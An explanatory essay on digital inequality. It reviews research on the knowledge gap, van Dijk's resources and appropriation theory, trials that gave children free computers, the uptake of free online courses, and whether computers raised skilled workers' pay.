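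A newspaper strike provided a different kind of test. In 1959 Merrill Samuelson gave people an 11-question quiz on current events in a community whose newspapers had been on strike for a week and in a nearby one that still had its paper. College-educated people averaged 5.46 correct answers with a paper and 4.51 without one, while people with a high-school education averaged 4.38 and 4.07. Losing the paper seems to have lowered the college-educated group's score by almost one correct answer and the high-school group's by only a third of one, as the hypothesis predicts. However, nobody had tested either community before the strike, and the one that kept its paper was better off.

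Tichenor and colleagues also ran their own experiment in 1968, in which 600 people in Minneapolis and St Paul read science articles and told an interviewer what they remembered. Education correlated more strongly with understanding when the topic had already received a lot of publicity. That was true in all four comparisons, but each involved only about 200 readers, and sampling error could account for any of the differences. The largest was between a correlation of 0.28 for more publicised topics and 0.12 for less publicised ones.

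The internet weakens some of the five reasons and strengthens others. An explanation of a tax credit can stay online for years after newspapers stop covering it. But an internet user can avoid political news completely, while a newspaper reader passes it on the way to the sports pages. Van Deursen and van Dijk (2014), in *The digital divide shifts to differences in usage*, argue that the internet should divide people more than older media because it demands more choice and skill. They cite Wei and Hindman (2011), who found that socio-economic status was more strongly linked to seeking information online than to using traditional media for information.

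### Van Dijk's theory in five statements

People get more than knowledge from the internet, so Van Dijk proposed a broader theory called resources and appropriation theory. "Appropriation" is his word for taking up a technology through all four kinds of access.

Van Dijk starts from the American sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Durable Inequality* that large inequalities follow divisions between categories of people, such as employers and employees or citizens and foreigners, more than differences in individual ability. Some of van Dijk's categories are personal, such as age, gender and health, and others are positions in society, such as job, education, household and country. Both kinds give people different amounts of five resources: time; money and possessions; technical ability and motivation; people who can help; and a culture in which using digital media brings status.

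A person can be ahead in one category and behind in another. Van Dijk gives the example of a young Jamaican woman who teaches in the United Kingdom. Her age, profession and country of residence make her likely to be well connected, but her low income, minority status and lack of anyone at home to share a computer with make it less likely.

The theory consists of five statements, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

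| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Unequal social positions give people unequal resources. | People in different positions have different amounts of money, time and help, even if they are equally able. |
| Unequal resources cause unequal access. | Access changes when people's resources change but their positions do not. |
| Unequal access also depends on the technology. | The same groups differ less when the technology is simpler or cheaper. |
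| Unequal access causes unequal participation in society. | People who gain access do better than similar people who don't. |
| Unequal participation reinforces unequal positions and resources. | The benefits of use later improve people's positions, and they go mainly to people who were already ahead. |

Rosa's case shows how the statements could form a loop. Her cleaning job pays badly, and none of her colleagues handle documents all day. She has only a phone, so she gives up on the housing form. If her claim lapses, she has less money, and a laptop becomes even harder to afford.

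The first statement is about society in general rather than technology, and few people would dispute it. Comcast's discount supports the second, since a cheaper connection brought families online before anything else about their position had changed. The history of television and the computer supports the third. The last two account for most of the theory's social importance but have the least evidence. Van Dijk called research on the effects of unequal access "very scarce" in 2013. By participation he means having a job, social contacts, a political voice, cultural activities, mobility and the benefits of citizenship, so a full test would need data on all of these.

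### Who spends more time online, and on what

*Internet adoption and usage patterns are different* (Goldfarb and Prince, 2008) found, in a survey of 18,439 Americans, that people with more income and education were more likely to have adopted the internet by December 2001. Among adopters, however, people with less income and education spent more time online. This is the opposite of what one might expect if the internet mainly benefits people with more resources.

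Cornell University's summary of the research, *Folks below the 'digital divide' would use the Internet more if they had it* (2008), reports that families with internet access and incomes below $25,000 averaged 11.6 hours a week online. Those with incomes between $25,000 and $75,000 averaged 8.9 hours, and those above $75,000 averaged 7.7. These figures allow for differences in age, race, number of children and type of area.

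Goldfarb and Prince considered four explanations for why poorer internet users spent more time online. Poorer people might have more leisure, but all income groups reported about the same amount. They might find the internet more useful, but they mostly did the same things with it as everyone else, apart from more chat and games. The poor families who paid for a connection might have been unusually keen on it, but the pattern remained after a statistical correction for this. That left the opportunity cost of leisure, meaning the value of what a person could otherwise do with the time. A lawyer who could spend the evening on paid work or at a concert gives up more by going online than someone without those options. This explanation covers two different situations, though. A poorer user may be online because an extra hour of work would earn him little, or because he can't afford the concert.

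Later research by Boik, Greenstein and Prince, quoted in Kling's blog post *An Outbreak of Laziness, or ?*, showed the same pattern from 2008 to 2013. Households with incomes of $25,000 to $35,000 spent 92 minutes a week more online at home than those with incomes of $100,000 or more.

More educated people dominated computer use in the Netherlands in the 1980s and 1990s, but by 2010 less educated people were using computers more. In September 2011, van Deursen and van Dijk surveyed 1,481 Dutch internet users about what they did online. Respondents spent an average of 3.1 hours a day online in their free time. Highly educated people spent 49 minutes a day less than those with little education, after allowing for age, sex, income, employment, experience and place of residence. Disabled people spent an hour and a half a day more than people with jobs.

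Respondents also reported how often they did various things online, on a five-point scale from never to daily. Van Deursen and van Dijk grouped activities that tended to go together into seven types. The table gives differences in points on that scale, again after allowing for the other characteristics.

| Type of use | High education compared with low | Aged 65 or over compared with 16 to 29 |
|---|---|---|
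| Information | +0.25 | −0.58 |
| Personal development (courses, job vacancies) | +0.22 | −0.82 |
| News | +0.20, not significant | −0.81 |
| Leisure (downloads, hobbies, browsing) | +0.03, not significant | −1.15 |
| Shopping and selling | −0.05, not significant | −0.62 |
| Social interaction | −0.21 | −1.33 |
| Games | −0.51 | −1.06 |

Digital divide researchers call differences like these a usage gap, and they are in the direction van Dijk predicted. More educated people searched for information and looked for courses and jobs more often, while less educated people played games and chatted more.

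The differences by education are small, however, except for games. A quarter of a point is a quarter of the distance between two neighbouring answers, and the differences by age are two to six times as large for information, personal development and social interaction. All the characteristics together account for only about 15% of the variation in information use and 22% in personal development, so someone's education would be a poor guide to what they do online.

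Among people with the same level of education, those with higher household incomes also read more news. Each step of about €10,000 on van Deursen and van Dijk's income scale went with a news-reading score 0.08 points higher, so a €50,000 difference in income would go with a difference of about 0.4 points. That is twice the difference by education, which was not statistically significant.

Van Deursen and van Dijk expect the age gap to shrink, because older people are taking up games and social media and today's young users will grow old. They expect the education gap to last longer. This is plausible, but a survey from one year cannot show how the gaps change over time.

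These results also show how hard it is to prove the theory wrong. It can explain educated people spending more time online as an inequality in access, and less educated people later overtaking them as an inequality in what people do with that time. Both explanations can be true, but a critic could fairly ask van Dijk to name in advance a pattern of use that would count against his theory. To do that, he would need to be able to say which uses are advantageous.

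### What counts as capital-enhancing use

Researchers often describe the advantageous uses as "capital-enhancing", meaning likely to improve a person's education, work, finances or health. Hargittai and Hinnant (2008) studied these uses among 270 young American adults. According to van Deursen and van Dijk's summary, those with more education did more capital-enhancing things online, such as looking for political or government information, exploring careers and reading about financial and health services. All the participants were young, so a difference between generations cannot explain the result.

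Hargittai and Hinnant also identified skill as a link between education and use. Better educated people had more online skill, and more skilled people made more capital-enhancing use of the web. But skill apparently doesn't explain the whole difference. Van Deursen and van Dijk cite Helsper and Galacz (2009), who found that less educated people were the least likely to use the internet for education and economic purposes even when their access and skills were similar to other people's. Interest, free time and job demands could explain the rest.

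The term "capital-enhancing" can be criticised for presenting researchers' preferences as a finding. Professors read the news and look up government policy, and they have classified these as the good uses. Prince was unusually frank about this in the Cornell summary, referring to "things we don't care about like chat and games". Van Deursen and van Dijk acknowledge that the idea of a usage gap rests on a value judgement. For a disabled man who seldom leaves the house, an hour playing an online game with friends may be worth more than an hour reading about pensions.

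Economists usually avoid such rankings by letting people's own choices determine value. In *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them*, Goolsbee and Klenow used people's wages and time online to estimate what the internet was worth to them. Their estimate was about 2% of full income (roughly what someone could earn by working all the time), or several thousand dollars per user. This kind of calculation includes time spent on games as well as time spent on news.

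Online activities are also poor evidence of benefit. Someone who looks at job vacancies every day may be worse off than someone who never looks because they already have a job. Sick people look up more medical information. Eynon, Deetjen and Malmberg complain in *Moving on up in the Information Society* that researchers often treat internet use as if it were a result, although shopping online does not necessarily save money and reading about health does not necessarily improve it.

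The best reply is to measure what people gain from what they do online. Calling an activity "capital-enhancing" is then a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Games count as beneficial if they lead to friendships or jobs, and reading about pensions does not count if it changes nothing for the reader. Researchers still have to decide which results to count, but it is much easier to agree that a job or a friend is worth having than that news is better than chat.

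For *The Compoundness and Sequentiality of Digital Inequality* (2017), Van Deursen, Helsper and colleagues asked 1,101 Dutch internet users in November 2014 about 36 online activities and about the economic, cultural, social and personal results of using the internet. The list of results included both finding a job and feeling happier because of online entertainment.

Their figures partly support the distinction. Playing games, listening to music and watching videos had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.18 with the four kinds of economic result, while using the internet for work or job hunting had a correlation of 0.68 with getting a work-related result. But the same leisure activities had a correlation of 0.48 with results such as feeling happier. Leisure use may therefore do little for people's income but still benefit them in other ways.

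Some online activities brought people benefits other than the ones they seemed to be for. Taking part in online discussion and looking for clubs correlated more strongly with a sense of belonging (0.58) than with joining an organisation (0.52). In *Collateral benefits of Internet use*, Van Deursen uses "collateral benefits" to mean gains outside the area of life an activity belongs to. Sorting activities in advance into useful and useless would miss these gains.

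Internet use can also harm people. The sociologist Ellen Helsper, a co-author of the 2017 paper, writes for the OECD that the third-level divide includes differences in negative as well as positive results. A survey limited to gains would count the bargain a man found online but miss his losses at an online casino.

### Whether disadvantages build on one another

Van Deursen and colleagues asked whether digital disadvantages accumulate, and described two ways this could happen. In compound exclusion, someone who lacks one thing also lacks others of the same kind, so a person who gets no financial benefit from the internet may get no social benefit either. In sequential exclusion, one lack leads to another, so poor skills may limit what a person does online, which in turn limits what they gain from it.

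Van Deursen and colleagues found evidence of compound exclusion, although it was uneven. All types of use were positively correlated with one another (0.15 to 0.68), as were all results of use (0.15 to 0.75), so people who missed out on one benefit were somewhat more likely to miss out on the rest. But the correlations among economic results were only 0.17 to 0.35, and someone who saved money on purchases had often gained nothing at work. They conclude that closing a gap in one area would not automatically close it in another.

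The analysis of sequential exclusion used path analysis, as in the Dutch skills tests. People who were better at operating the internet were also better at finding information, handling social contacts and creating content. People with these skills used the internet more, and those who used it more reported more benefits. Education was linked to skills, but also directly to later stages. Among people with similar skills and use, those with more education still reported more benefits from property (mainly buying and selling online), work and education. Someone with a degree may get more from the same job advertisement because employers want people with degrees.

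The strong links between use and results partly come from the scoring. Van Deursen and colleagues gave a result of zero to anyone who never did the corresponding activity. This makes sense, because nobody can get a certificate from an online course without taking the course, but it produces a high correlation even if doing more of an activity brings no further benefit.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose half the respondents never look for courses online, so they score 1 for use and 0 for results. The other half score 2, 3 or 4 for use and anywhere from 1 to 5 for results, with every combination equally common, so the two scores are unrelated within this group. The correlation across everyone is still 0.72. The highest correlation in the Dutch study was 0.71, for education, where the average use score was so close to 1 that most people had evidently never done any of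 the activities. The comparison is rough because Van Deursen and colleagues rescaled some of their scores. Their correlations show that people who do something online get more from it than people who don't, but provide little evidence about whether doing it more often, or better, would help.

The questions about results were also hard to answer accurately. Respondents had to say whether they had found a job online that they could not have found offline. A woman who saw a vacancy on a website cannot know whether a friend would have told her about it a week later.

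Other Dutch research reached similar conclusions about who benefits. For *Investigating Outcomes of Online Engagement*, van Deursen, van Dijk and Helsper asked a representative sample in 2013 how they benefited from the internet in many areas of life. According to van Dijk's *Digital Divide: Impact of Access* (2017), young and highly educated people benefited more than older and less educated people, while men and women differed only in political benefits. *The Third-Level Digital Divide* (van Deursen and Helsper, 2015) concludes that people of higher status gain more because of what they achieve through the internet, not because they use it more extensively.

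LSE (2016), from Helsper's university, summarised that research and named carers and disabled, retired and unemployed people as the groups that benefited least. Yet disabled people spent much more time online than employed people in the 2011 survey, so more time online evidently need not bring more benefits. Part of the difference in benefits may come from which benefits were counted. For example, a retired woman cannot find a better job online, however skilled she is, but she loses nothing by not finding one.

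### Why correlations cannot settle the loop

Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys that question each person only once. If educated, skilled people use the internet for courses and report better jobs, van Dijk's theory could explain the pattern. But their education, skills, online habits and jobs could also all result from ambition, or from having parents with money and connections. In that case, taking away the internet would change much less than the correlations suggest.

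The order of the steps is also uncertain. Hargittai and Hinnant treated skill as a cause of use, but people also learn by using the internet. Researchers cannot use a path model to tell which causes which, because they choose the direction of each arrow before estimating its strength. If the model contains only education, skill and use, with a link between every pair, it fits the data equally well whether the arrow runs from skill to use or from use to skill. Van Deursen and colleagues expect influence to run in both directions and call for studies that follow people over time.

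Eynon and colleagues followed 2,155 people through four rounds of a British survey, about five years apart, from 1997–98 to 2012–13. They ranked social class in four levels, from the long-term unemployed to managers and professionals. They then estimated whether internet use and class each predicted the other in the next round, allowing for age, sex, education and health. People who used the internet in one round tended to be in a higher class in the next than non-users who had started from the same class.

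This is better evidence for van Dijk's last two statements than any single survey, because internet use came before the change in class. But ambition could still explain both why someone went online in 2002 and why they were promoted in 2006. An employer might also have given internet access to staff it already planned to promote. The early rounds recorded whether people used the internet but not what they did with it, so the study cannot show that capital-enhancing use led to the change in class.

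Internet use increases inequality only if people who were already ahead use it more or gain more from it, so showing that it benefits people is not enough. If everyone went online and gained equally, the gap would stay the same, and if people at the bottom gained most, it would shrink. In *Utilising a Critical Realist Lens to Conceptualise Digital Inequality*, Eynon (2023) interviewed 30 less well-off Britons who were digitally competent and used the internet for a broad range of purposes. People like them lack the advantage that the theory associates with their access, skill and varied use.

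How quickly the loop increases an advantage depends on how strong its links are and how long each cycle takes. Suppose that each of the four links, from position to resources, from resources to access, from access to participation and from participation back to position, passes on half of an advantage. One cycle then adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%, to the original advantage. If the gains compound, the advantage doubles after about eleven cycles. That would be alarming if a cycle took a year but would hardly matter if it took a generation. Nobody has measured all four links in the same people, or how long a cycle takes.

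Van Dijk wrote in 2017 that correlations had not been enough to find the causes of access, "let alone the effects". To isolate the effects, researchers need cases in which people got a computer or a connection for reasons unrelated to their social position or ambition, such as when they won it in a lottery or their school gave every pupil a free laptop.

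## Who gained when computers and online learning were made free

From the 2000s, governments and researchers gave computers to many children who had none at home, often using a lottery or an income limit to decide who got one. Studies of these schemes show what happens when price is no longer an obstacle.

Accounts of this research often confuse three findings that can't be distinguished by an average exam score. A study may find no benefit on average, although some pupils gained and others lost. It may find that only advantaged pupils gained, which would widen the gap between rich and poor even if the average rose. Or pupils may have learned something that exams don't cover, such as how to organise files.

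### Average effects on school results

Fairlie and Robinson (2013), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement*, describe a lottery for home computers in 15 schools in California's Central Valley. They surveyed 7,337 pupils and enrolled 1,123 who had no computer at home. Their average age was 13. In late autumn, 559 of the enrolled pupils, chosen at random, received a refurbished computer worth $400 to $500. The others had to wait until the end of the school year. The researchers provided no training, because they wanted to isolate the effect of the computer.

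By the end of the year, 81% of the first group and 26% of the second said they had a computer at home. The second group used computers for 4.2 hours a week, and the first group used them for 2.5 hours more. The first group's grades were no better. The average difference was −0.02 points on a four-point scale, where a B+ is worth 0.33 more than a B. The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −0.10 to 0.06. On the state tests, the interval was −0.15 to 0.05 standard deviations in English and −0.16 to 0.04 in mathematics.

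These intervals are for the effect of the giveaway. The effect of owning a computer could be about twice as large, since the giveaway raised ownership by only 55 percentage points. That would put the range for both tests at very roughly −0.3 to 0.1, so the experiment gives stronger evidence against a large benefit than against moderate harm. It also ended after a few months, perhaps before pupils had learned to use the computers well.

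A much longer trial in Peru used the XO, a cheap laptop that the One Laptop per Child project designed for children in poorer countries and supplied to the Peruvian government. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied 318 rural primary schools after 15 months. The scheme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18 but had not improved academic performance.

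Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, report results up to 2019 for 531 schools that a lottery had assigned either to receive laptops or to serve as a comparison group. They ruled out an improvement of more than 0.05 standard deviations on national exams taken in the second year of primary school. Pupils in the laptop schools were no more likely than those in the comparison schools to finish school or go to university. The comparison schools later got some laptops, but the results were the same for the earlier years, when the difference in access was larger.

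Whether the laptops did any harm is less clear. An earlier version of the research, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), reported that the laptops significantly reduced the share of pupils who completed primary and secondary school. The 2025 version, *Laptops in the Long Run* by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, found no significant effect on completion, but the share of primary pupils who moved up to the next year fell by one percentage point.

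In Romania, children's grades fell considerably when their families got vouchers towards a home computer. The government offered the vouchers, worth €200 each, in 2008, and 52,212 low-income families applied. It gave out 35,484, starting with the poorest families, and the money ran out at a monthly income of about $27 per family member. Families just below this cutoff were otherwise much like those just above it, who got no voucher. Nobody knew in advance where the cutoff would be, so families could not understate their income by just enough to qualify.

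*Home Computer Use and the Development of Human Capital* (Malamud and Pop-Eleches, 2010) compared families on either side of the cutoff for a voucher, using interviews with 3,354 of them the next spring. A voucher made a family over 50 percentage points more likely to own a computer. It also lowered children's grades in mathematics, Romanian and English by about a third of a standard deviation. The estimates for mathematics ranged from a fifth to a half, depending on the statistical model. Parents and children reported the grades, but their answers agreed more than 90% of the time.

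Differences in how children used the computers may explain why results were worse in Romania than in California. The Romanian ministry of education offered 530 free lessons for the new computers, but only 9% of the families interviewed had any educational software installed, while 65% had games. Children whose families won a voucher played more games, read less for pleasure and may have done less homework. In California, pupils with a new computer spent an extra 0.8 hours a week on schoolwork, 0.8 on games and 0.6 on social networking, and did as much homework as before. J-PAL's *Impact of Home Computers on the Academic Achievement of Low-Income Children* suggests that home computers may have been more of a novelty in Romania. This is plausible, but neither study tested it.

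There is some evidence that a free-laptop scheme in India improved mathematics scores. *Access to technology and foundational math proficiency among students* reports that scores were 2.3% higher among secondary pupils who may have been exposed to the scheme. The improvement appeared in 2012 and 2014 but was negligible in 2013. The 2.3% is a percentage of the average score, so it cannot be compared with the effects reported in standard deviations.

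These studies also show that simply comparing children who own computers with those who don't is misleading. The Romanian vouchers lowered grades, but among families that did not get one, children with a computer had higher grades, probably because children whose families bought computers were already doing better at school. Fairlie and Robinson mention a similar problem. Estimates from ordinary survey data were nearly ten times as large as the effects in the experiment that gave computers to community-college students.

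### Benefits that exams miss

Romanian children with a voucher scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on a 12-question test of computer knowledge. They also said they were better at operating a computer and using its applications, but not at using email or the web. Only 14% of the families had the internet, and the vouchers did not change that.

The same children also scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. A gain of that size would be important, but the estimate shrank substantially when Malamud and Pop-Eleches compared only the families closest to the income line. In Peru, laptops had no effect on abstract reasoning, vocabulary or memory.

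The gains in computer skills were also narrow. Pupils in Peru became better at using the XO, but their skills with desktop computers improved only slightly and their internet skills did not improve. In California, pupils who received a new computer were no more likely than those who did not to know how to download a file, email a file or save a report. There was room for improvement, since only about half of the pupils without a new computer knew how to download a file.

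These studies mostly covered medium-related skills, and no study followed the children into work to see whether these raised their pay. A computer may also help the rest of the household. If Rosa shared a home with her niece, a free laptop might not improve the niece's grades but might let Rosa upload her proof of income. Researchers looking only at school records would miss that benefit, and would also have missed the jobs that parents apparently gained from Comcast's cheap broadband.

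### Whether better-off children gain more

In California, the computers had no clear effect on pupils at any level of earlier attainment, so the average of zero did not come from large gains for strong pupils cancelling out losses for weak ones. Every pupil in the experiment started without a home computer, and the schools were poorer than average for California, so the results can't show how much richer children benefit from computers. But they suggest that giving computers to pupils who lack them would not, by itself, bring their grades closer to those of other pupils.

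Vigdor and Ladd (2010; final version with Erika Martinez, 2014), in *Scaling the Digital Divide*, studied a much wider range of families, using more than half a million yearly records of North Carolina pupils in grades 5 to 8 from 2000 to 2005. They compared each pupil's test scores before and after the family got a computer, and found that scores fell by 1% to 1.3% of a standard deviation.

A drop this small matters little for a child, and the computer may not have caused it. Scores were already falling before the purchase, so some parents may have bought a computer because their child was struggling.

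Vigdor and Ladd also examined how test scores changed as broadband companies entered different areas at different times. When an area reached four or more providers, mathematics scores fell by nearly 3% of a standard deviation among pupils who received free or reduced-price school lunches, but did not change among other pupils. Reading scores fell by 2.5% of a standard deviation in the first group and 1.2% in the second. Vigdor and Ladd concluded that universal access to home computers and fast internet would widen the gap in achievement. The gap would widen because poorer pupils lost more, not because better-off pupils gained.

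This conclusion is less secure because the estimated harm from broadband was greater for pupils who had no computer at home, although they could hardly have used broadband there. Vigdor and Ladd's explanation is that broadband prompted some families to buy computers, so those still without one were a more disadvantaged group. That could be right, but something else in these areas may also have changed at the same time.

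They suspected that better-off parents supervised computer use more effectively, but they had no measure of supervision. The Romanian interviews included one. Where parents had rules about homework, the voucher's harm to grades was about half as large, and children still gained computer skills. Rules limiting computer use reduced the gain in skills without protecting grades. Malamud (2019) argues in a later overview that parents have an important role in monitoring how children use technology. But parents who set homework rules may differ from other parents in many other ways. In California, children with a curfew or limits on television did no better with a new computer than children without such rules.

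An experiment in Texas comes closer to showing a benefit only for the advantaged, if prior attainment counts as an advantage. According to Vigdor and Ladd, schools there gave pupils laptops in a programme that also included software and teacher training. The average effect was indistinguishable from zero, but pupils who started with high test scores gained significantly more than the others.

### Who used free courses and lessons

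People have to choose to use free teaching material. In the early 2010s, universities began to offer massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone could take for free. Supporters said they would "democratize education". Hansen and Reich (2015), in *Democratizing Education?*, tested this claim with records from 68 courses that Harvard and MIT ran between 2012 and 2014. They matched the addresses of 164,198 American participants to census data on their neighbourhoods.

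Participants lived in neighbourhoods with a median household income of $69,641, compared with a national average of $57,643. Among those aged 13 to 17, the difference was almost twice as large, at $23,181. The table shows how teenagers' odds of joining a course, and of earning a certificate once they had joined, rose with three measures of socio-economic status. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

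| One standard deviation more of | Odds ratio for joining | Odds ratio for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood income ($30,536) | 1.59 | 1.13 |
| Neighbourhood education (1.27 years) | 2.09 | 1.32 |
| Parents' education (2.92 years) | 2.97 | 1.28 |

Most of the inequality was in who enrolled. A teenager whose parents had about three more years of education was roughly three times as likely to enrol and, after including the difference in completion, nearly four times as likely to earn a certificate (2.97 × 1.28 = 3.8). Among participants of all ages, the odds of earning a certificate rose by only 6% or 7% with each standard deviation of neighbourhood income or education.

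This is good evidence about who used the courses, but it doesn't show who learned from them. Someone who watched two lectures may have got everything they wanted, and someone with a degree may have had little use for a certificate. The courses also reached too few people to have much effect on national inequality. The matched participants were 57% of the Americans aged 13 to 69 who took part, which implies a total of about 288,000, or one in 800 people in that age range.

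Families had a much stronger reason to look for free lessons when schools closed in March 2020. The economists Andrew Bacher-Hicks, Joshua Goodman and Christine Mulhern found that American internet searches for online learning resources had roughly doubled by April. The increase was larger in areas with higher incomes and better internet access.

More than 2.5 million pupils were using free mathematics lessons from Zearn, a non-profit organisation. LA School Report, an education news site, reported that participation fell in low- and middle-income areas after schools closed but rose in high-income areas. By 11 October 2020, according to Good Morning America, participation was 3.9% above its January level in high-income areas and 10.3% below it in low-income areas.

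The gap may not have lasted. *The Impacts of COVID-induced School Closures on Inequality in Education Outcomes*, a paper in a student research journal, finds that most of it had disappeared by May 2021. Zearn reported that it widened again during the omicron wave of Covid and then began to narrow.

The lessons were free, but a pupil at home still needed a device and a connection, so the difference cannot all be attributed to how much families cared about learning. Teachers often decided whether a class used Zearn. A fall in participation could mean that children had stopped learning mathematics online, or that their school had switched to another program. The figures also grouped pupils by the income of the area around their school, rather than by family income.

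### Whether technology amplifies existing differences

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, offered a general explanation for results like these in his 2015 book *Geek Heresy*: technology amplifies the capacity and intent that people and institutions already have. Computers can help a good school do more, but will not fix a bad one. Similarly, a child who would rather play than study will use a computer to play more.

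On this view, even equal access can widen a gap. Suppose one child learns ten new things a week and another learns four. If a computer helps each learn 50% more, they learn fifteen and six. The gap grows from six to nine, although the first child still learns two and a half times as much as the second.

Toyama's claim fits several findings. Peruvian schools gained little from laptops when teachers' digital skills had not improved and classes hardly used the machines. Romanian children mostly used their new computers for games. Teenagers with educated parents were the most likely to take up free university courses. Hansen and Reich also cite earlier research in which richer schools created more free wikis, websites that pupils can edit together.

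The Californian experiment fits Toyama's argument less well. If computers amplify ability, pupils who already had good grades should have gained more than those with poor ones, but neither group gained. Toyama could reply that a few extra hours of computer use a week were too few to have much effect, or that pupils needed help from adults, which nobody provided.

Heavier use by richer families doesn't prove that they gain more, either. Hansen and Reich cite the children's television programme *Sesame Street*. Early research found that advantaged children watched it more and learned at least as much from watching. Later research found that it narrowed the gap in school readiness. A child with few books and no nursery place may gain more from an hour of educational television than one who already has both.

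Teaching programs can also help weaker pupils. Malamud and Pop-Eleches cite a scheme in India in which children spent two hours a week on games in which they had to solve mathematics problems, and their test scores rose. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian later tested Mindspark, a program that adjusts its questions to what each pupil already knows. They held a lottery among 619 pupils in Delhi for free places at after-school centres, where each session combined about 45 minutes of the software with 45 minutes of small-group teaching.

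After four and a half months, pupils who had won places in the lottery scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi than those who had lost. Pupils at every starting level gained about the same amount. Relative to what they would otherwise have learned, the weakest pupils gained much more, because similar pupils who lost the lottery had made almost no progress. This is hard to explain as amplification, since multiplying almost no progress by any plausible number still gives very little.

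Toyama could answer that the centres supplied the missing capacity and intent, since they gave pupils a teacher, a timetable and no opportunity to play games instead. The trial can't show how much this mattered, because every winner was offered both the software and the teaching. Cueto and colleagues also note that technology has often worked in poorer countries when it came with extra teaching time and guidance. But if capacity is judged only by whether a programme succeeded, no result could count against Toyama's claim. To make the claim testable, he would need to define capacity and measure it before the computers arrive.

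The claim is more convincing for laptops supplied without lessons than for software that starts from what a child knows. Mindspark did part of a good teacher's job by finding out where each pupil was stuck and setting suitable exercises. This mattered in Delhi because many pupils were several years behind the curriculum.

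## Who gained at work

Adults often get new technology through an employer, who buys it to earn more or spend less. A worker gains if the technology makes her labour more valuable, and may lose if it does the same work for less.

Economists call a technology skill-biased if it raises the productivity or pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled workers. They usually count people with a college degree as skilled, so "skill" here means schooling rather than digital skill. In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2013) distinguish two forms of this bias. Under relative bias, productivity grows proportionally more for skilled workers. For example, a technology might raise a lawyer's pay by 10% and a cleaner's by 2%, which widens the gap between them but still leaves the cleaner better off. Under strong bias, skilled workers' productivity grows while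 unskilled workers' productivity falls, so the cleaner ends up worse off.

### Which tasks computers took over

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) proposed an explanation for why technological change was skill-biased. They treated each job as a set of tasks and asked which of them a computer could do. What they call routine tasks, such as adding up accounts or monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line, are those a machine can do by following explicit rules. Nonroutine tasks are those whose rules nobody can write down well enough for a machine to follow. Some are abstract, such as solving a new problem, persuading a client or managing staff, and others are manual. Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading handwriting. Machines can now do both, so the line between routine and nonroutine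 tasks moves as technology improves.

Routine work can still require skill. A bookkeeper needs more schooling than a cleaner, but computers took over much of the bookkeeper's arithmetic. Rosa cleans offices where the furniture and the mess vary, so her work is nonroutine and manual. On this account, the computers of the time would neither have replaced her nor helped her much.

Autor and colleagues express the argument as Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computing, N is nonroutine labour and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much nonroutine work matters. They add R and C because they assume that computers and routine workers can do exactly the same tasks.

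Suppose β is 0.5 and firms have 100 units each of routine and nonroutine labour and no computers. Output is 100, and one more unit of either kind of labour would add about 0.5. Computing then becomes cheap enough for firms to buy 300 units of it, and output doubles to 200. An extra unit of nonroutine labour now adds about 1, but an extra unit of routine labour adds only 0.25. If pay follows productivity, nonroutine workers earn twice as much as before and routine workers half as much. Routine workers can avoid the loss only by moving into nonroutine work, which is easier for some than for others.

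To test the model, Autor and colleagues combined American census and survey data from 1960 to 1998 with official descriptions of each occupation's tasks. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more abstract work, and the change was concentrated in industries that were computerising quickly. Those industries showed little sign of it in the 1960s, before most of them had computers. The shift also took place among workers with the same level of education, so rising education cannot fully explain it. They calculate that the model can account for 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

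### Computer users and pencil users

Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, estimated that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than similar workers who did not.

The size of this premium depends on which workers are compared. In the working paper, Krueger (1991) found that computer users earned 38% more in 1989 before any adjustment. The difference fell to 21% among people with the same education, experience, sex and other personal characteristics, to about 14% among those who also had the same detailed occupation, and to about 11% among those who also worked in the same industry. Since every adjustment lowered the premium, adjusting for differences he could not measure might have lowered it further.

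Krueger tested whether employers were paying for computer skills themselves. People who used a computer only at home earned 7% more than non-users, while those who used one only at work earned nearly 18% more, so being the kind of person who likes computers did not seem to explain most of the premium. He also surveyed temporary employment agencies, which estimated that a secretary typically earned $12.77 an hour with computer skills and $9.14 without. Most of the agencies trained their temps before placing them, nearly always at the agency's expense, even though the temps were free to leave afterwards. This suggests that the skills were worth money. But secretaries are a favourable case, because typing documents was a large part of their job.

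He then estimated how much computers had contributed to the growing value of education. Between 1984 and 1989, the pay gain from an extra year of schooling rose from 7.6% to 8.6%. After he allowed for computer use, it rose only from 6.9% to 7.5%. Computers could account for about 40% of the increase if the whole pay premium for computer users was an effect of using computers.

DiNardo and Pischke (1997) challenged that condition in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*. Their three German surveys showed a computer premium much like the American one. But they also showed a similar premium for using pencils, and large premiums for using calculators and telephones and for sitting down at work. Giving a builder a chair would not raise his wages, so a premium for people who use a tool does not show that the tool raises their pay. Krueger's own results showed signs of the same problem, since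 the best-paid use of a computer was email, probably because senior executives used it.

The pencil result shows that we can't take the pay gap between computer users and non-users as the amount by which using a computer raises a person's pay. But computers may still have affected pay in ways that this comparison misses. Suppose computers make graduates more productive and firms compete to hire them. A graduate who never uses a computer may also get a rise, because she could otherwise leave for a firm that would pay her more. Graduates who use computers would then earn no more than those who don't, even though computers had raised the pay of both. A clerk can also lose his job to a computer he has never used.

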